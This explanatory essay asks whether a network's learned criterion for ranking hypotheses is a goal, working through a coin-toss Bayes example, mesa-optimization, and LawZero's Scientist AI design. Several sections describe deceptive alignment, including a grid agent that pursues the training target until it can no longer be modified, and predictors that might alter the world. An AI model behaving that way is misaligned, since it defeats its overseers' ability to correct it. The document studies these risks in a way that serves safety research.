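# Whether a learned criterion for ranking hypotheses is a goal of the network

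## Ranking hypotheses, and what "goal" can mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the function does well on examples. Many networks learn to make inferences, such as estimating a diagnosis from test results or the next word from a run of text. To do this well, a network may learn to compare several explanations of its input and keep those that some internal score ranks highest. Programmers don't write this score; it arises in training because it helps the network make better inferences. AI safety researchers disagree over whether such a learned score is a goal of the network.

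The disagreement matters because a system with goals about the world may act to achieve them, perhaps in ways its designers never wanted, while a system that only sorts explanations might answer questions without trying to change the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a design for safe AI on this difference in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Scientist AI, a project of the research organization LawZero, centers on a network called the Predictor, which would estimate how probable statements are without preferring that any of them come true. Whether that is possible depends partly on how a network ranks hypotheses and partly on what "goal" means.

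### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A hypothesis here is a candidate explanation of the data that assigns probabilities to observations. Suppose a coin lands heads in 8 of 10 tosses. The hypothesis "fair" gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and the hypothesis "0.8 heads" gives it 0.8. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the tosses. If the coin comes from a mint that bends one coin in ten so that it lands heads with probability 0.8, and the rest are fair, the prior is 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "0.8 heads".

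The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. Under "fair", any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability 0.5¹⁰, or 0.000977. Under "0.8 heads", a sequence with eight heads and two tails has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or 0.00671, so this hypothesis fits nearly seven times better. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, and the result is the posterior:

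P("fair" given the tosses) = (0.9 × 0.000977) / (0.9 × 0.000977 + 0.1 × 0.00671) = 0.567

"Fair" fits the data worse but still has the higher posterior, because its prior was so much higher. Its posterior of 0.567 means that 56.7% of the mint's coins that land heads 8 times in 10 tosses are fair. To predict the next toss, one averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, which gives heads a probability of 0.567 × 0.5 + 0.433 × 0.8 = 0.630. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive.

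### Inference in one pass and inference by search

A trained network can arrive at 0.630 by mapping the ten tosses directly to a prediction. Prior-data fitted networks, which practitioners use on tables of data, work this way. Developers train them on many artificial datasets, each from a task drawn at random from a prior, to predict a held-out outcome in each. The training loss is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true outcome. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) shows that any predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the posterior predictive by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when they agree. Bayesian prediction is therefore the unique optimum. If a network were trained on coins from the mint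 to predict the eleventh toss from the first ten, its best possible prediction after eight heads would be 0.630. The loss does not score 0.567, and the network might or might not compute that number on the way to its prediction.

Real networks come close to the optimum but do not reach it. Hülskamp and colleagues trained a network on artificial tables for which they could approximate the correct answer, using 24 separate runs of a slow sampling method per task. The gap was small, and widest at dataset sizes that were rare in training. Larger networks and more data did not close it entirely, since in further tests networks that differed only in their random starting point and training data still disagreed with one another.

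Inference by search generates candidates and scores them one by one. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes a system in which each hypothesis is a rule written in ordinary English. One language model applies the rule to examples, another proposes a revision, and the program accepts or rejects the revision by comparing the likelihoods of the two versions. A variant of the method also weights the surviving rules by likelihood before averaging their predictions. On a task whose hidden rule was that the digits of a number have an even sum, this variant was right on every test item in every run. An unweighted vote of five independently found rules averaged 67.2%, since wrong rules outvoted right ones. The program cannot compute how probable its language model would have found a given rule in advance, so this prior affects which rules are proposed but not how they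 are compared.

One system can use both methods. The Predictor in the Scientist AI design either answers directly or averages over intermediate statements proposed by a companion network, the Explainer. In all these cases, people designed the generate-and-score loop. The question is harder when a network has learned such a loop in its weights.

### The loss that selects networks, the score that selects hypotheses

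The training loss and the scoring criterion are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. The training loss selects networks by guiding changes to the weights during training, and it plays no part in the computation once training ends. The scoring criterion is the quantity, computed inside the finished network, that determines which hypotheses the network keeps or prefers on a given input. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the quantity that selects networks the base objective, and reserves "mesa-objective" for the criterion of a network that itself runs a search.

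*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system in which both levels can be inspected. A language model proposes natural-language concepts that might cover a few examples, and the system weights each one by prior times likelihood. The researchers fitted the prior's parameters to human judgments. The criterion was therefore selected for agreement with people, but its formula for weighting concepts does not refer to human judgments.

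A learned criterion can be wrong. For example, the network in the coin case might score each hypothesis by multiplying the square of its prior by its likelihood. "Fair" would then score 0.81 × 0.000977 and "0.8 heads" would score 0.01 × 0.00671, giving "fair" a probability of 0.922 after division by the total. Training could easily leave this error in place. If the two hypotheses in every training example had equal priors, squaring the priors would not change the final probabilities, so the loss would be the same under either criterion and training would not favor the correct one. The error would appear only when the priors were unequal.

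Squaring the prior counts it twice, a mistake that existing models of human judgment can represent. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a study of motivated reasoning, uses a form of Bayes' rule from the economist David Grether that puts separate weights on the prior and the evidence. One setting of the study's parameters gives the prior a weight of two and the evidence a weight of one, exactly as in the coin example. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) also fits separate strengths for the prior and the likelihood.

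For coins from the mint, the squared prior gives worse predictions than Bayes' rule. It gives the next toss a 0.523 probability of heads, when the correct figure is 0.630. At this rate of heads, it also needs about eleven more tosses than Bayes' rule to reach the same probabilities. After 16 heads in 20 tosses, Bayes' rule gives "fair" a probability of 0.160, while the squared prior still gives it 0.632.

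Yet the error doesn't favor heads or tails. If the two are swapped throughout, so that the coin lands tails 8 times in 10 and the rival hypothesis is "0.8 tails", the criterion again gives "fair" 0.922. The error favors whichever hypothesis was more probable beforehand. The criterion's inputs are a prior and ten past tosses, and nothing in it yet favors one outcome of a future toss over another.

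The flaw may be hard to detect from the network's answers. Squaring the priors of 0.9 and 0.1 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, so the faulty network gives the same answers as a correct network with a prior of 0.988 for "fair". Language models, which nobody trained specifically on coins, raise the same difficulty. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested started out biased toward heads and then updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though older tosses seemed to count for somewhat less. They attributed most of the remaining error to bad priors. In *BayesBench* (2026), by contrast, smaller models often kept their predictions too close to 0.5 over 100 tosses, and larger ones frequently pushed theirs toward 0 or 1 when the correct estimate was near neither.

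Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, explain why a single prediction reveals so little. They gave nine models evidence about a coin, added new tosses, and measured how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For a Bayesian, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones, whether they are given as a list or as a count. For the nine models, a list of 64 was worth between 20 and 53 new tosses, and a count of 64 between 9 and 151. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, both forms were worth 58 to 67. So the way these models weigh evidence depends on how it is written, which fits poorly with the idea that they apply one fixed rule in every case. However, these measurements of behavior don't show what computation produces it.

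### Searching for explanations and choosing among outcomes

Epistemic search looks through candidate explanations and scores them by how well they account for the evidence. World-directed optimization chooses actions or outputs by the outcomes they are expected to cause. Suppose a player wins a dollar if the next toss of a coin lands heads, and can first swap the coin for one known to land heads 60% of the time. Working out whether the original coin is fair is epistemic search, and deciding whether to swap it is world-directed optimization.

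| | Epistemic search | World-directed optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Explanations: "fair", "0.8 heads" | Actions: keep the coin, exchange it |
| Inputs to the score | Each hypothesis, its prior, and the evidence in hand | The expected outcomes of each action, and a value for each outcome |
| Fixed during the search | The evidence and the world that produced it | Beliefs about what each action would cause, and the values |
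| Use of the winner | It becomes a belief, or the basis of a prediction | The system carries it out, and the world changes |

Under Bayes' rule the player keeps the coin, because 0.630 is greater than 0.6. Under the squared prior the player exchanges it, because 0.523 is less than 0.6. A bad criterion for evidence can therefore change what happens in the world. But if the dollar is paid for tails instead, both players reverse their choices while their posteriors stay the same, so the preference for heads came from the payoff rather than from the criterion.

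Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes perception, which changes beliefs to fit the world, from action, which changes the world to fit a goal. He also shows that the mathematics alone doesn't settle which is which. In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a goal can be written as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. For example, a creature whose distribution is concentrated almost entirely at a body temperature of 37°C assigns a low probability to being cold, so it puts on a coat. Updating beliefs and acting then both minimize quantities based on improbability. A score in the form of a log probability could therefore belong in either column of the table, and to tell which, one has to look at what the search varies and what it holds fixed.

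The two kinds of score differ formally in whether their scale matters. A classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine also presents, says that preferences meeting four consistency axioms can be represented by a utility function, a number for each outcome, whose average the agent maximizes. The scale of these numbers is arbitrary, since doubling every utility changes no choice. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that such numbers are only the form of a goal, and that its meaning is the preference ordering they represent. Scores for hypotheses can't be rescaled in the same way. In the coin case, doubling the logarithm of both scores leaves "fair" ranked first but raises its probability from 0.567 to 0.632, which is wrong for coins from the mint.

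### Four senses of "goal"

People who argue over whether a scoring criterion is a goal often use the word differently. At least four senses are in circulation.

1. *A criterion represented inside the system.* Hubinger and colleagues use "goal" for what a system itself optimizes for, as opposed to its "purpose", which is what something else optimized it to do.
2. *An aim read off behavior.* The goal is whatever objective best accounts for what the system does, whatever its internal workings. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) warns that on such terms one may credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill.
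3. *A disposition to change behavior when its effects change.* This is the idea behind the causal test for agents in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022).
4. *A preference among outcomes.* In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, all else being equal.

Some accounts need more than one of these. Abel and Ho define a goal as a representation that controls behavior and combines with new knowledge. They give the example of a rat that has learned where the water is in a maze. If the water moves and the rat soon stops going to the old location, that is evidence of a goal, whereas continuing to go there is evidence of a habit. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that any account will yield an objective measure, whether it starts from behavior or from internal mechanism.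 That may be too pessimistic about mechanism, but behavior alone does make measurement difficult because, as Levine notes, the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of belief and goal.

Whether a learned criterion for ranking hypotheses is a goal of the network depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is any criterion represented inside the system, then a network that explicitly scores hypotheses by squared prior times likelihood has one, though a poor one. If a goal is an aim inferred from behavior, the same network could have several, from "forecast well" to "stick with first impressions", and choosing among them makes little difference. If a goal is a disposition to bring about some result, we would need to know what the network does when its forecasts begin to affect the coin, say because someone with a magnet reads them. A network that keeps applying the same formula to the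 same tosses has no such disposition. If a goal is a preference among outcomes, the scoring rule doesn't give the network one, because it treats heads and tails alike.

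## The view that any internal selection criterion is a goal

In the broadest of these senses, a goal is any criterion by which a system internally selects among options. Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defended this usage in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that when a model searches a large space of options and selects by some criterion, that selection greatly influences what the model produces. The criterion, he said, "has become an objective of sorts", so the model's developers should want it to be one they like.

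The criterion a network uses to rank hypotheses can strongly influence its predictions. Suppose a network ranks hypotheses by likelihood alone, ignoring the prior, and its candidates include one for each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses. The candidate that names the observed sequence gives it a probability of 1, against 0.00671 for "0.8 heads", so it ranks first, but it is useless for predicting the eleventh toss. If the only candidates were "fair" and "0.8 heads", the same criterion would cause a smaller error, giving heads a probability of 0.762 instead of the correct 0.630. The more candidates a search covers, the more likely it is that one of them scores high because of a flaw in the criterion.

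### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective function, and explicitly represents that function. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that fits this description. A network might learn to generate explanations of ten coin tosses, score each by squared prior times likelihood, and keep the best few.

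To be a mesa-optimizer, a network has to carry out the search in its own computation. A network that maps the ten tosses straight to a forecast doesn't search, however good the forecast is. The system of Zhang and colleagues, in which a program accepts or rejects proposed rules, does search, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer because people wrote the loop. A network that weighs every hypothesis and averages all their predictions is harder to classify, since it never looks for the hypotheses that score highest. But when there are too many hypotheses to weigh, a network has to select some and drop most of them.

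A hypothesis isn't obviously an output, a policy, a plan or a strategy, so whether it counts depends largely on how broadly "or similar" is read. The paper's examples support a broad reading. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through settings of a network's weights. Each setting of a predictive network's weights assigns probabilities to observations, as a hypothesis does. Hubinger and colleagues also describe the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting among possible outputs, which fits a network that reports "fair" better than one that uses "fair" only as a step toward a forecast. But that wording is probably loose, since a plan that a network considers and rejects isn't an output either.

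For the network to represent its score explicitly, its internal activity must contain a quantity for each hypothesis, and the selection step must use that quantity. A network with many separate rules of thumb might rank hypotheses in the same order without any such quantity. The quantity can also be easy to misread. In an interview, Daniel Filan asked Hubinger about a maze program with a variable named "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and a function named "my_maximizer", which in fact minimizes. Hubinger answered that the program's mesa-objective is the negative of the named quantity, because the program finds short paths. Similarly, the coin network could store the negative logarithm of each score, 7.14 for "fair" and 9.61 for "0.8 heads", and choose the hypothesis with the smaller value, but its criterion would still be squared prior times likelihood.

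Such a network therefore plausibly qualifies as a mesa-optimizer, with squared prior times likelihood as its mesa-objective. The definition doesn't restrict what an objective function may take as input, so a function of a prior and some past tosses qualifies just as well as a function of how much money a plan would earn. The definition is harder to apply to a real network. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is hard to tell whether a given model is one because researchers can interpret networks only to a limited extent.

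### Purpose, goal and behavior

Their contrast between purpose and goal keeps the definition from covering everything that works well. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm. The person who searched through possible designs and chose that one was the optimizer. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture. The cap and the classifier each have a purpose but no goal. The same is true of a network that maps coin tosses directly to forecasts, whose purpose is to achieve a low log loss. The network that ranks hypotheses has the same purpose, but by this definition it also has a goal.

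A third notion is the behavioral objective, which is informally whatever a system appears to pursue. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behavior, would recover. Every system has one. A bottle cap's could be a function that returns 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, which is trivial. On AXRP, Hubinger gave a more interesting example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at about professional level. It behaved as if it was trying to win, but he guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent objective inside.

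The difference matters because two systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues prefer a definition based on mechanism. Training selects for internal structure as well as behavior, for instance by favoring simple structures, so one has to know the internal structure of two equally successful networks to predict which one training will produce.

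### Why varied tasks might favor internal search

The definition would be of little practical interest if training never produced networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that it may do so when tasks are varied, and they support this with a small model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options, so that choosing one of 1,024 hypotheses takes ten bits. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. It can build a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, at a cost of f(x), and spend the rest on tuning the network's responses directly. Tuning has to be divided among the N situations, whereas search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. The best amount of search is therefore

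x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x, subject to P − f(x) ≥ 0

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². One more bit of search requires about 2x/N more bits of tuning per situation, so the gain equals the added tuning at x = N/2.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best search (x*) | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
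| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Search hardly helps when there are two kinds of situation, but with twenty, training does best by using every bit for search. x* stays at 10 for any larger N because there are no more bits to use.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. One is that each situation needs a completely different policy. After Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader objected that the language model GPT-2 handled many tasks with a single prediction policy. Similarly, one short formula gives the right forecast for every sequence of tosses of coins from the mint, so a network that has learned it doesn't need to search. The case for search is stronger when the right hypothesis differs from one dataset to the next and there are too many candidates to prepare for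 in advance, as with hidden rules about the digits of numbers.

Another assumption is that the number of bits needed to build a search doesn't depend on N. A reader replied that an efficient search needs knowledge of its domain, and the reply from the paper's side conceded that the number is at best roughly independent of N. The model also omits the difficulty of getting started. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may bring no benefit. Suppose any search takes 30 bits on top of x². With ten kinds of situation, the best searching network then gets 9.5 bits per situation, which is worse than the 10 available without search. With twenty, it gets 8.4 against 5, but small steps might still never lead to that network. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computation time to discourage search, because search is slow,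 and a preference for short descriptions to encourage it.

Readers of the post also doubted that search is needed for good performance. One argued that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play chess well. The reply was that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, is probably at International Master level without its tree search, which is strong but not superhuman. Another reader described a game in which heuristics seem hopeless. Two players take turns adding a letter to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, the string's first bit decides the winner. Presumably most practical problems lie between chess and this game.

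A further objection, raised by one reader, is that search generalizes well only if the system can identify its options, predict their consequences and value those consequences correctly. This affects planning more than inference, because a network that ranks hypotheses only needs to work out how probable each one makes the evidence it already has. If varied tasks do favor internal search, search over explanations may therefore be easier to learn than search over plans. The model doesn't distinguish between the two, since x is the number of bits of selection, whatever the network selects. The formula therefore doesn't imply that the learned criterion would concern outcomes in the world.

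Later writers have repeated the argument with more confidence. *Institutional AI* (2026) claims that varied environments make mesa-optimization likely in capable systems because encoding the responses directly would take exponentially more parameters. The toy model doesn't support that claim, since its bits per situation without search fall as P/N. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the idea to next-word prediction. The 2019 paper hardly discusses that case, as it focuses on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Both claims concern what training could produce. In 2021 Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time did no such search, and experiments on transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have since tested parts of the question.

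### When the learned criterion differs from the loss

If a network learns a criterion, training checks it only through the network's outputs. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to the objects and the second to the doors. They call the red-seeking agent pseudo-aligned because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. An agent whose objective agrees everywhere is robustly aligned. An agent that gets lost in the new maze shows neither kind of alignment.

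Criteria for ranking hypotheses can be pseudo-aligned too. For example, a criterion that squares the prior agrees with Bayes' rule wherever the competing hypotheses have equal priors. The same is true of any other power of the prior, so training data with only equal priors are consistent with infinitely many criteria. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability and expect it to make pseudo-aligned objectives more common than robustly aligned ones.

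"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes cases in which a system with a bad objective performs well because of a mistaken belief. Its example is a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and falsely believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. The robot cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. The coin network could be in the same position. Suppose it squares its priors but wrongly takes the prior for "fair" to be 0.75 instead of 0.9. Squaring turns odds of 3 to 1 into the correct odds of 9 to 1, so the network correctly forecasts heads with probability 0.630. If it then learned the true prior, its forecast would fall to 0.523, which is too low.

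The analogy with the maze is limited because the red-seeking agent goes somewhere its designers didn't intend, while the coin network makes a poor forecast. Someone may act on that forecast, but the error favors no particular result of the next toss. Both count as pseudo-aligned, since the term describes a mismatch between the learned objective and the training objective, whatever the learned objective is about.

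### Where the concern narrows

Hubinger and colleagues count many things as optimizers, but they are particularly concerned with those whose objectives and search procedures "generalize to the real world". A hypothesis score does generalize in one respect, since prior times likelihood can rank explanations of a fever as readily as explanations of coin tosses. But it ranks only explanations. It doesn't rank a future in which the next toss lands heads above or below one in which it lands tails, because neither future is a hypothesis about the coin or a piece of evidence already in hand. By contrast, the maze agent's objective ranks a future in which the agent reaches something red above one in which it doesn't, whether or not there is a maze.

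Joar Skalse, another of the paper's five authors, separates the two cases in *Two senses of “optimizer”*. One kind of optimizer computes the solution to a formally specified problem, such as a linear program, and the other acts on its environment to change it. This is close to Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. The first kind may be better at solving linear programs than the second, so the difference isn't one of power. Skalse adds that the group knew of the difference while writing the 2019 paper, though the paper's definition covers both kinds.

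The paper also assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though a footnote adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Hubinger and colleagues write there that they are ultimately worried about optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective". A network that always scored hypotheses by squared prior times likelihood would be coherent in that it applied one rule throughout. Language models may not be even that consistent, since Li and colleagues found that the weight models give to old coin tosses depends on how the tosses are written down. But the coherence that makes an objective dangerous produces consistent attempts to move the world in one direction, and applying one rule to all evidence doesn't produce that.

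The most serious danger in the paper is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with a different objective does what training rewards so that training won't change that objective. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid of nine squares is rewarded in training for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B at the start, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this therefore does best by going to A until training can no longer modify it.

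Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behavior:

1. The mesa-optimizer has an objective that extends across parameter updates, so that it matters to the objective what happens after training has changed the weights.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

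A network that only ranks hypotheses could meet the second and third conditions, because both concern what it represents as true. It can rank the hypotheses that these tosses come from a training set and that training will stop at some point like any others, and both may even improve its predictions. But it would not meet the first condition. Suppose the squared-prior network faces five questions and training can correct it after the first two. To protect its criterion, it would have to answer the first two by Bayes' rule and the last three by its own rule. It would then have to rank answers by how often it would use the squared prior later, and its score has no term for that. The network would therefore use the squared prior during training too, where the loss could correct it if some examples had unequal priors.

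The 2019 paper supports calling a hypothesis score a mesa-objective, but its most serious argument doesn't apply to such a score alone. It would apply if the network also had an objective about its own future. Hubinger and colleagues think such objectives are most likely when training encourages them, for example when an agent's actions in one episode affect later episodes.

### What Hubinger has since written about predictors

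Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, ask how people could safely use language models that only predict. They compare such a model to one that predicts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which text gets from the world into the training data. In a footnote they say that the original definitions of inner and outer alignment don't really apply to predictive models, and that they won't discuss mesa-optimizers.

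Yet they still speak of goals, describing one kind of well-behaved predictor as having internalized "the goal of predicting 'camera' observations". They consider several internal structures plausible for a highly capable language model, and only the deceptive agent has a goal other than some form of prediction. Another of these structures, which they call a general inductor, is very close to the networks considered here. It keeps many hypotheses about what its data represent, weights them by Bayes' rule, and averages their predictions. They class it as non-deceptive, although they would prefer a model with a fixed idea of which physical process produces its data.

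Much of their concern is with what a model predicts, since a model that predicts the output of an unsafe AI system may produce unsafe output itself. They also care how far ahead its objective extends. A purely predictive model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can. An agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy might instead make some poor predictions now to make later ones easier, and might even deceive its developers. Both could be described as having the goal of predicting well, so that description doesn't distinguish them.

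They also think a prediction objective is easier to instill than most. In the 2019 paper, pseudo-aligned objectives have an advantage because there are many of them and some will be simpler than the intended one. But most of the complexity of predicting text lies in modeling the world, which any capable model must do anyway. They consider the rest almost trivial to encode, whereas an objective like satisfying human preferences would need a long specification. Training would therefore be less likely to settle on some other objective. The argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that a predictor must also learn which data it is predicting, which adds complexity.

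Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues see a further risk in how a predictor manages its own computing resources. It might come to treat the rest of the world as one of those resources and begin changing the world to help it predict. They doubt that behavioral tests could reliably identify such a model. They hope that the correct boundary between model and world is more natural to learn, or that tools for inspecting the network's internals will help.

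## The view that scoring by evidence expresses no preference about the world

Hubinger counts any criterion that guides a search as a goal. Researchers at LawZero use the word more narrowly. They hold that a system can be very good at weighing explanations by evidence without preferring any particular outcome. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whoever is under the tree, and someone who knows the law can predict the fall without wanting it to happen.

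### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some states of the environment to others and to favor behavior that fits that preference.

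On this account, a system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, affordances and goals, so taking away any one should remove much of the danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the same account in 2025, gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. The Scientist AI design keeps the intelligence and cuts back the affordances and goals. The Predictor's only output is a probability, which limits its affordances, but people may still act on that probability, so the design's safety depends heavily on whether the Predictor has goals.

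A system is goal-directed if it breaks "an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Programmers could have built a chess engine to lose instead of win, so its preference for winning reflects a choice between alternatives.

Swapping heads and tails in the coin example is a test of this kind, and the network that squares its priors passes it. But the mint bends its coins only toward heads, so before any toss even Bayes' rule forecasts heads with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.53. A lopsided forecast is therefore a sign of preference only if the prior and the evidence don't account for it.

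*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that a goal requires a persistent state, to keep track of what the system values. A network's weights can serve as that state, since they persist from one query to the next and can hold a preference as well as a memory can. For example, a chess network that picks its move from the current board alone still plays to win. So the Predictor could have a goal even though it keeps no record of earlier queries.

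### Predicting agents without being one

Anyone who predicts human affairs has to model people's goals. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting what agents will do, including their plans and deceptions, from being an agent that chooses its predictions to influence what happens. For example, a detective who works out that a burglar will return on Friday has represented the burglar's goal without sharing it.

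This distinction is harder to maintain for a language model, because predicting the next word can become an act. When someone samples from a model's predictions of how a con artist's letter continues, the model writes the con artist's letter. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. They say that a model of human text is not goal-directed relative to the text it learned from, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed, for example by running it inside a program that sets it goals or by training it on human feedback.

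The Predictor is meant to avoid this because its output is the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output might be 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. LawZero also changes the training data in a step it calls contextualization, which rewrites each text as a report that someone said something, unless the text records a direct measurement, the output of executed code or a proven result. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote that it does. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on such reports would learn more about the people making the claims, and its probability that the Earth is flat need not rise. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't yet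 give an algorithm for it.

### Proposing explanations and scoring them

The design also divides explanation between two components, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator and the estimator, and Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer and the Predictor. The Explainer proposes statements that might help to answer a query, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. Only the Predictor has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can benefit from the advice of a powerful but untrusted prover.

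The coin shows why this might work. After eight heads in ten tosses, suppose the Explainer proposes the statement "the coin is bent". The Predictor gives the statement a probability of 0.433, and averaging over whether it is true gives the same forecast for heads as before, 0.630. (The real system would estimate this average by sampling.) By the law of total probability, the average would be the same for any other statement, so an Explainer that chose statements to further some goal could waste computation but couldn't change the forecast.

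That guarantee requires the Predictor's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Suppose that it assigns 0.433 to "the coin is bent" but 0.70, instead of 0.567, to "the coin is fair". Averaging over the statement about fairness then gives 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.8, or 0.590. The Explainer could now switch the forecast between 0.590 and 0.630 by choosing which statement to use, so the size of the Predictor's inconsistencies limits its influence. Bengio and colleagues intend their training objective to penalize such inconsistencies. They also limit the Explainer's freedom by requiring it, when a query involves someone's claim, to include a statement about whether the claim is true.

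Preferences enter the system through code that people write. Before releasing an answer, this code has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the chance of outcomes the designers have listed as harmful. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds the figure. The designers choose the list of harms and the threshold for withholding an answer, and auditors can inspect both. These choices are not supposed to affect the 55% estimate.

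### Why the log loss might be neutral

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained with log likelihood is not goal-directed, because its objective is "a natural consequence of making observations". This claim relies on a result from Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022), which represents beliefs as probability distributions, each held with a degree of confidence. The inconsistency of a set of beliefs is the smallest total divergence from them, weighted by confidence, that any single distribution can achieve.

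Suppose someone forecasts heads with probability 0.630 and then sees tails. A distribution that matches this observation must give tails a probability of 1, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast is −ln 0.370, or about 0.994, which is the log loss of the forecast. Training on log loss therefore reduces the conflict between a network's forecasts and the data, and the calculation has no term that represents which outcome would be better.

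Richardson points out that anyone who trains on the log loss has in effect assumed that the distribution of the data is the true one. This is a belief about the world rather than a preference about it. He derives other familiar losses from other beliefs, such as squared error from the belief that labels and predictions both have Gaussian noise.

For a yes-or-no outcome, expected log loss and expected squared error are both lowest when the reported probability equals the true one, but they penalize mistakes differently. If a network gives probability 0.01 to something that then happens, its log loss is 4.61, which is 6.6 times the loss for giving it 0.5. Its squared error is 0.98, which is 3.9 times the squared error for giving it 0.5. A network too small to be right everywhere will probably make different mistakes under the two losses. Someone therefore has to decide which mistakes matter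 most, though both losses treat the two classes symmetrically.

### A classifier that gives one class double weight

Fornasiere and colleagues contrast the ordinary classifier with one that gives a class double weight, which they say does have a preference. Suppose a classifier reports a probability q that a patient is infected. Among patients with the same test results, a fraction p are infected, and training multiplies the loss on infected patients by w. The expected loss is

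L(q) = −wp ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that wp/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q). Solving for q gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If w is 1, the best report is p itself. If p is 0.3 and w is 2, the best report is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Reporting 0.3 would have an expected loss of 0.972, against 0.897 for 0.46, so training moves the classifier's report away from the true probability. A weight of 2 doubles the odds at every p, in this case from 3:7 to 6:7.

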